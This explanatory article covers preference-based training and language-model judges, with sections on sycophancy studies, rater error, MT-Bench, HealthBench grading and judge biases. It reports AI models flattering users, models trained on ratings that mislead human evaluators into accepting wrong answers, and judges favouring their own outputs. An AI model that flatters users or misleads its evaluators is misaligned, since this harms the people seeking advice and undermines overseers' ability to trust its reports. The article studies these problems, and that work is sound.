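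OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when users like the model in trials. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and might let volunteers try some versions early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement, the company conceded that a single default personality couldn't suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

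### Advice that people like

The users in OpenAI's trial may have known what they liked, but a button can't measure whether it was good for them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both what people liked and how it affected them, in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel that Reddit readers had judged to be their fault, then read a reply that either backed or criticized them. In the third, 800 people had an eight-turn conversation with a chatbot about a real conflict from their past. The table compares people who got supportive replies with those who got critical ones.

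| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, friendly or machine-like tone | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined quarrel, reply labelled as human or AI | +43% | −21% |
| Real conflict, live chat | +25% | −10% |

Participants rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher for quality and were more willing to come back for advice. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those who had read a supportive reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

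Many participants described the supportive chatbots as fair or objective. People rated the reply lower when told that an AI had written it, but the reply swayed them just as much.

The experiments compared supportive replies with disapproving ones and had no neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from critical replies making people doubt themselves, though the researchers found that participants often took neutral replies as support anyway. In the live chats, some people were also in the right about their own quarrels and had nothing to repair. The imagined quarrels are better evidence here, at least if Reddit's readers judged them fairly. In both cases, participants reported what they intended to do straight after reading or chatting, and nobody checked whether they did it.

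Even with these doubts, people gave higher ratings to the advice that left them less inclined to apologize, and a reward based on those ratings would train a model to give more of it. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models already endorsed what users had done, or planned to do, 49% more often than people did.

### Errors that averaging keeps

With enough raters, these mistakes may cancel out, depending on what kind they are. Bai and colleagues hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

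Suppose a rater's score is the response's true quality, plus an error b that all raters share, plus a personal error that averages zero and has standard deviation σ. If n people rate the response independently, the expected squared error of their average is:

b² + σ²/n

Only the second part shrinks as n grows. With b = 0.5 and σ = 1, the expected squared error is 1.25 for one rater, 0.29 for 25 and 0.251 for a thousand, and it stays above 0.25 however many raters are added.

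Adding raters helps less reliably with choices than with scores, because a majority vote improves on a single rater only if each person is more likely than not to be right. If each person is more likely to be wrong, adding people makes the result worse. In the study by Wen and colleagues that used the Arena reward model, individual raters accepted 46.7% of the wrong answers before training and 70.2% after. If all the wrong answers were equally convincing, a majority of five would have accepted about 44% before training and about 84% after.

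Real answers vary in how convincing they are, so these figures are only a guide. But the errors in that study were widely shared, not confined to a few gullible judges whom the others could easily have outvoted. Depending on the task and reward, 71% to 90% of the judges made more mistakes about the trained model than about the untrained one.

Majority voting can also discard a correct report of an error when only one rater finds it. In the first experiment by Hosking and colleagues, four people checked each response for errors, and the most common verdict counted. If one of them looks up a date and finds it is wrong, but the other three miss the error, the correct verdict is outvoted. For errors that take effort to find, it may be better to investigate whenever any rater reports one.

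Sharma and colleagues suggest pooling more people's preferences as one remedy for sycophancy, but pooling can't reveal whether most of those people are right.

### What preference gets right

People notice faults that no one thought to list, which gives preference a large advantage over an answer key. When Hosking and colleagues included a response to a different prompt, raters scored it below the proper response more than 97% of the time. A program that only checked facts could have passed it. Six of the ten kinds of error in their study, including repetition and irrelevance, lowered people's overall scores, and the other four rarely occurred.

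Reference answers, which scores such as BLEU depend on, are not a safe alternative either. In the same study, human-written references averaged 3.62 out of 5, in the middle of the four models' range of 3.49 to 3.79.

Training on preferences has also made models more truthful on some tests. Like InstructGPT, Anthropic's larger models improved on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, and the improvement grew with model size. Bai and colleagues credit this to having told workers that "lying isn't helpful". The test was multiple-choice, so it doesn't measure what a model makes up when it writes freely. But if people reliably preferred pleasing falsehoods, the scores should have fallen.

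### Helping raters judge better

One remedy is to employ evaluators who know more. The researchers who rechecked the responses for Hosking and colleagues found factual errors in about five times as many ordinary responses as the crowdworkers did, and OpenAI's testers sensed a problem that its users' votes hadn't revealed. Expertise isn't complete protection, since the students in the programming experiment knew Python well. Developers also have to act on expert judgment, and OpenAI followed the users' votes instead.

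Checking tools are cheaper, but paying annotators for more time may do more good. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, yet they reported errors in only about a fifth as many ordinary responses as the researchers did. They earned 60 pence for each pair of responses. At the typical hourly pay of just over £13, that is less than three minutes to check both responses for at least seven kinds of error, which leaves little time to look anything up.

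Asking raters about specific errors before they give an overall score seems to change what they value. In the same study, raters who first worked through a list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than the scores of raters who hadn't seen the list. Their answers about errors can also be misleading, because people who dislike a response tend to find errors in it. The responses shown with the wrong prompt got worse marks for factual accuracy, although the mismatch doesn't make a response false.

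Language models can help raters by writing critiques of a response, generating tests for a program or debating the answer in front of them. Wen and colleagues warned in 2024 that researchers had mostly not tested these aids on subtle, misleading errors, the kind raters most need help with. An aid that catches typing mistakes might not help raters spot a false claim that is well argued.

Sharma and colleagues tried the simpler approach of adjusting the reward model rather than the raters. Before scoring a response, they added an exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. When they used these scores to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the chosen responses were consistently less sycophantic than those picked with the ordinary scores. The reward model evidently contained some information about truth that its usual scores didn't fully reflect.

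Delayed ratings would address the gap between what people like and what helps them. A developer could ask users to rate a response again after a week, when they have run the code or sat the exam. The GPT-4o update was an accidental test of this idea. People liked the model in a short test, but its faults became clear over a weekend of wider use.

Delaying the rating helps only if the rater experiences the consequences of the advice and connects them with it. A programmer will find out if a command deleted their work. But if a chatbot assures someone that they were right in a quarrel with their sister, they may never hear her side, and could rate the advice just as highly a month later. For such advice, developers would need to measure something other than satisfaction, such as whether the siblings are speaking again.

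## Language models as judges in place of people

Developers can also replace human raters entirely with a model judge, a language model that compares or scores responses. AlpacaEval uses a model judge, as did many of the experiments on training and length.

Developers use language models as judges mainly because they cost less than people. Hosking and colleagues paid crowdworkers 60 pence to check a pair of responses. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) put the price of a careful comparison at about a tenth of a US cent with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.5 cents with Claude Sonnet 4. At those prices, a developer can run thousands of comparisons on every new version of a model, without waiting for people to read the responses.

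A language model's judgments are also easier to repeat than human ratings, which can vary with who is working that day. A developer can send the same judge the same prompt a month later and expect nearly the same verdict, provided the model has not changed. Soumik used GPT-4o under a general name that OpenAI can redirect to a newer version, so those results may not be exactly repeatable.

### One judgement, step by step

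Suppose a developer wants to compare the explained answer about Venus with the flawed one. A typical procedure, close to the one Soumik used, goes like this:

1. A program fills in a template with instructions, the user's question and the two answers. The explained answer is A and the flawed one is B.
2. The judge writes its reasons and a verdict, which can be A, B or a tie. A low temperature keeps chance from affecting the verdict much.
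3. The program extracts the verdict. Judges usually write in JSON, a format that puts each item in a labelled field. If a judge ignores the format, the program searches the text for a verdict or records an error.
4. The program sends the same answers in the opposite order, so that the explained answer is now B.
5. If both verdicts favour the same answer, that answer wins. If they conflict, the program records a tie.

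A verdict of "A" followed by "B" is therefore a win for the explained answer. If the verdict is "A" both times, the judge picked whichever answer came first, so the result is a tie. Many developers skip the last two steps to halve the cost and put the answers in random order instead.

### Testing a judge against people

MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected answers from six models and had GPT-4 and 58 people compare them. The people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. The table shows agreement on answers to the first part of each question.

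| Who agreed with whom | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Two random choosers | 33% | 50% |

The 85% figure became the standard argument for model judges, but it leaves out about a third of the comparisons, including every case in which GPT-4 contradicted itself when the order of the answers changed, because the researchers counted these as ties. With ties included, GPT-4 did slightly better than a person on the first part of the questions and slightly worse on the second (66% against 67%).

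It may seem odd that a judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each person independently picks the more popular answer with probability p. Two people then agree with probability:

p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 81% when p is about 0.89. A judge that always picked the more popular answer would agree with a randomly chosen person 89% of the time, because it would make none of the individual errors that lower agreement between two people. GPT-4's 85% therefore suggests that it was good at predicting the majority's choice, which is useful, but not that it detected anything people had missed.

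When someone's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation. People called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some had presumably made a mistake, but others may just have been swayed by a persuasive argument.

### Agreeing with people and being right

The average agreement rate also depends on which pairs are included. One of the six models was LLaMA-13B, which had no training as an assistant, and almost anyone can tell its answers from GPT-4's. For pairs of models that far apart, GPT-4 and people agreed nearly 100% of the time. For closely matched models, agreement fell to about 70%. If a fifth of the pairs are hard, a judge that gets 95% of the easy pairs right and guesses at random on the hard ones will score 86% overall. Developers care more about the hard pairs, because they mostly want to compare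 a new model with a slightly older one.

The opening example in the paper by Zheng and colleagues shows another limit, apparently by accident. A user asks how the US central bank's bond purchases affect daily life. One model barely answers. The other gives three examples, the first of which is that mortgage rates may go up. This is wrong, because buying bonds raises their price and pushes interest rates down, but GPT-4 picked the second answer and called it "relevant and accurate". The second answer was still the better one, and most people would have chosen it too, so agreement rates would not reveal that GPT-4 missed the error.

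The researchers did test for errors of this kind in maths. They showed GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten problems, in both orders, and in 14 of 20 trials it accepted a wrong answer as correct. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems when asked separately, so the answers it was judging must have misled it. Telling it to work out the solution before judging cut the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem before it saw either answer, then including its solution in the judging prompt, cut them to 3.

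*JudgeBench* (2024) collected difficult pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. A GPT-4o judge told to write its own answer first picked the correct answer in 57% of pairs, where random guessing would get 50%. Today's models can solve far harder problems than GPT-4o, but they also have to judge answers from stronger models. A judge that can't solve a problem still has little basis for choosing except how convincing each answer looks.

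### Order, length and self-preference

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. To test for it, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed judges the two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. Claude-v1 picked the first answer in both orders 75% of the time. This is a harsh test, since people might not be able to tell the answers apart either.

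Soumik reports that position bias is now negligible, at 0.04 or less on a scale that runs to 1. However, that test used two identical answers, and the judges of 2023 also passed it by calling identical answers a tie. On ordinary MT-Bench comparisons, Soumik found that GPT-4o declared 4% ties when it saw the answers in one order, but the share rose to 21% when the program used both orders and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. The order must therefore have decided at least one comparison in six.

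Length bias is easy to test by lengthening an answer without adding information. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers with numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list, and put the reworded list before the original, so each point appeared twice. As judges, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each chose the longer version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 chose it 9% of the time.

A judge may also favour answers from its own model. One study compared the win rate each judge gave its own model with the win rate people gave it. GPT-4's rate for itself was about 10% higher than people's and Claude-v1's was about 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The judges also favoured some other models, and the researchers concluded that they had too little data to confirm a self-preference. A cleaner test would show the judge the same answer in two models' styles, but rewriting an answer tends to change its quality.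 A practical precaution is to add a second judge from a different company. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of a medical test, does this whenever the main judge and a tested model have the same developer.

The largest bias that Soumik measured was for formatting. Given the same content as plain prose and with headings, lists and bold text, Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for the formatted version was +0.76, where +1 would mean choosing it every time and 0 no preference. Three other judges scored between +0.40 and +0.72, and GPT-4o scored +0.10. Two people who looked at 30 of these pairs chose the formatted version only 57% of the time. (One of the two was Soumik.)

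### Padding an answer and cutting one short

A judge that prefers long answers may be responding to their length or their completeness. Soumik tested five judges from 2024 and 2025 on two sets of answers to separate these effects.

For the first set, a model expanded 50 short answers without adding facts, from an average of 64 words to 178. The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge picked the longer answer, minus the share in which it picked the shorter one. An unbiased judge would call every pair a tie and score 0. For the second set, a program cut 25 thorough answers to about 40% of their length, stopping at the end of a sentence, so the longer answer in each pair was better.

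| Judge | Padding score | Picked the complete answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

Three judges favoured padding and Claude slightly disfavoured it, although its score of −0.12 is a net difference of only six pairs. All five nearly always recognized the complete answer. For the three that favoured padding, this is weak evidence that they can judge completeness, because a judge that always picked the longer text would score 100%. The results for GPT-4o and Claude are better evidence that a judge can distinguish completeness from length. The incomplete answers were cut drastically, so the test doesn't show whether a judge would notice one missing warning in an otherwise full answer.

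The first set is also flawed, because in 16 of its 50 pairs the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik scored these pairs by actual length, so in about a third of the test the longer answer was the one without padding.

Soumik then tried several corrections. The one that did best on MT-Bench presented the answers in both orders and had the judge reason step by step and score each answer for accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. The table shows how often each judge's verdict matched the human one on 400 comparisons, including ties.

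| Judge | Agreement with people, uncorrected | Agreement, corrected | Padding score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 65.0% | 69.5% | +0.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | +0.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | +0.36 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | +0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | +0.14 |

The gains for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash are statistically solid, and the gain for Llama is less certain. But the same correction made four of the five judges favor padding more. Asking judges about completeness and depth may lead them to reward extra text, but that can't be the whole reason, because GPT-4o's padding score rose almost as much when it was only asked to reason step by step. No correction reduced length bias in every judge, so a developer who wants to remove that bias still needs a statistical adjustment like AlpacaEval's.

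Judging the answers in both orders helped on some datasets and hurt on others. On MT-Bench, people called 24% of the comparisons ties, so a program that turns conflicting verdicts into ties will often match them. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially attractive. A tie is therefore always wrong, and using both orders lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73% to 62%. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%.

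### Grading by written criteria

A developer can have the judge apply a rubric instead of asking it which answer is better. The best-known test of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 conversations about health, some written by models and others by people trying to make models fail. OpenAI drew up 48,562 criteria with 262 physicians who had worked in 60 countries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, and HLTH (2025) reports that each is weighted by how important physicians judged it to be.

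Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public version of the test, explains the scoring. The judge reads the conversation and one criterion and decides whether the response meets it. Each criterion needs a separate request, so one response may take 10 to 20. Some criteria describe faults and carry negative points. The score is:

score = points earned / total of all positive points

In one example, a patient is nervous about starting insulin. The response earns 5, 7, 6 and 4 points for four things it should do, and loses 8 if it makes up clinical information. A response that does all four scores 22/22, or 100%. If it also invented one clinical fact, it would score 14/22, or 64%.

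The choice of criteria can decide whether a long or a short answer wins. Suppose a user has burned a finger on the stove, and the rubric gives 5 points for telling them to hold it under cool running water and 3 for saying when to see a doctor. The short answer does both in two sentences. The long answer does both and also explains how heat damages the layers of the skin. The result depends on the third criterion:

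| Third criterion | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explains how heat damages skin (+2) | 8/10 = 80% | 10/10 = 100% |
| Includes background the user doesn't need (−2) | 8/8 = 100% | 6/8 = 75% |

HealthBench mostly rewards coverage. Completeness accounts for 39% of its criteria and communication quality for 8%. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used 41,180 of the criteria to grade Google's AI summaries, and about 70% of those criteria described content to include.

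OpenAI concedes that long answers have more chances to earn points, and it now adjusts scores for length. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) subtracts 2.99 points on a 100-point scale for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-5.1 had a slightly higher raw score than GPT-5, 64.2 to 63.1, but its answers averaged 4,222 characters and GPT-5's averaged 2,904. After the adjustment, GPT-5 scored 57.7 and GPT-5.1 scored 50.9.

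OpenAI set the size of the penalty by running several models at different verbosity settings and measuring how much their scores changed (*GPT-5.5 Instant System Card*, 2026). The penalty therefore also removes credit for useful detail, as length adjustments generally do. Answers under 2,000 characters gain points at the same rate, so by this formula a blank reply would earn about 12 points.

### How well the grader matches physicians

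To check the judge, GPT-4.1, OpenAI had physicians decide whether responses met 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. They found the criterion met in 77% of their judgements, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time. A measure called macro-F1 guards against this. For each verdict, met or not met, it counts the true positives (TP), where judge and physician both gave that verdict, the false positives (FP), where only the judge did, and the false negatives (FN), where only the physician did:

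F1 = 2 × TP / (2 × TP + FP + FN)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". For the judge that always answers "met", F1 is 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is only about 0.44.

According to Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, GPT-4.1 scored 0.709, about the same as physicians' agreement with each other. That is not a very high standard, since physicians split on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases, even though most cases had only two physicians. The odds of a split were about two and a half times as high when the conversation left out information or was ambiguously worded, but no higher when medicine has no settled answer. Clearer test conversations should therefore reduce the disagreement somewhat, although missing information explains only about 3% of its variation.

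### Where people are still needed

For ordinary written answers, a good model judge in 2026 is about as reliable as one more human rater. Soumik's best judge matched the human verdict on 71% of MT-Bench comparisons, while two people in the original study agreed on 63% to 67%. The samples differ, so this comparison is rough. On HealthBench, *MeditronFO* (2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.698 for Gemma 4, a model anyone can download, and 0.672 for individual physicians measured against their colleagues. *JHealthBench-L* reports lower scores for its judges (0.667 to 0.674) than for the physicians (0.728), but on only 52 cases.

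Language model judges that can look things up are probably better than ordinary raters at finding factual errors, since crowdworkers with a few minutes per response miss most of them. OpenAI uses a judge with web access to find these errors, but the system card doesn't compare it with people.

People still have to choose the criteria a model judges by and check its judgements. *MeditronFO* found Gemma 4 more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for one conversation and stricter on those shared by many, so no single correction makes their scores comparable. Only human judgements can show which model is closer to physicians' views. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians graded 159 responses to check an automatic grader. To pass, the grader had to do at least as well as the lower quartile of the physicians' own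 scores, a fairly forgiving standard.

Model judges have also been less accurate with audio than with text. *Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested the audio version of GPT-4o on comparing recordings for qualities such as pronunciation and clarity. The model was right 67% of the time, compared with 76% for people, and it did little better than chance at telling which of two people was speaking faster. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

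People also know what they meant by their own requests, while a judge, like a hired rater, has to guess.
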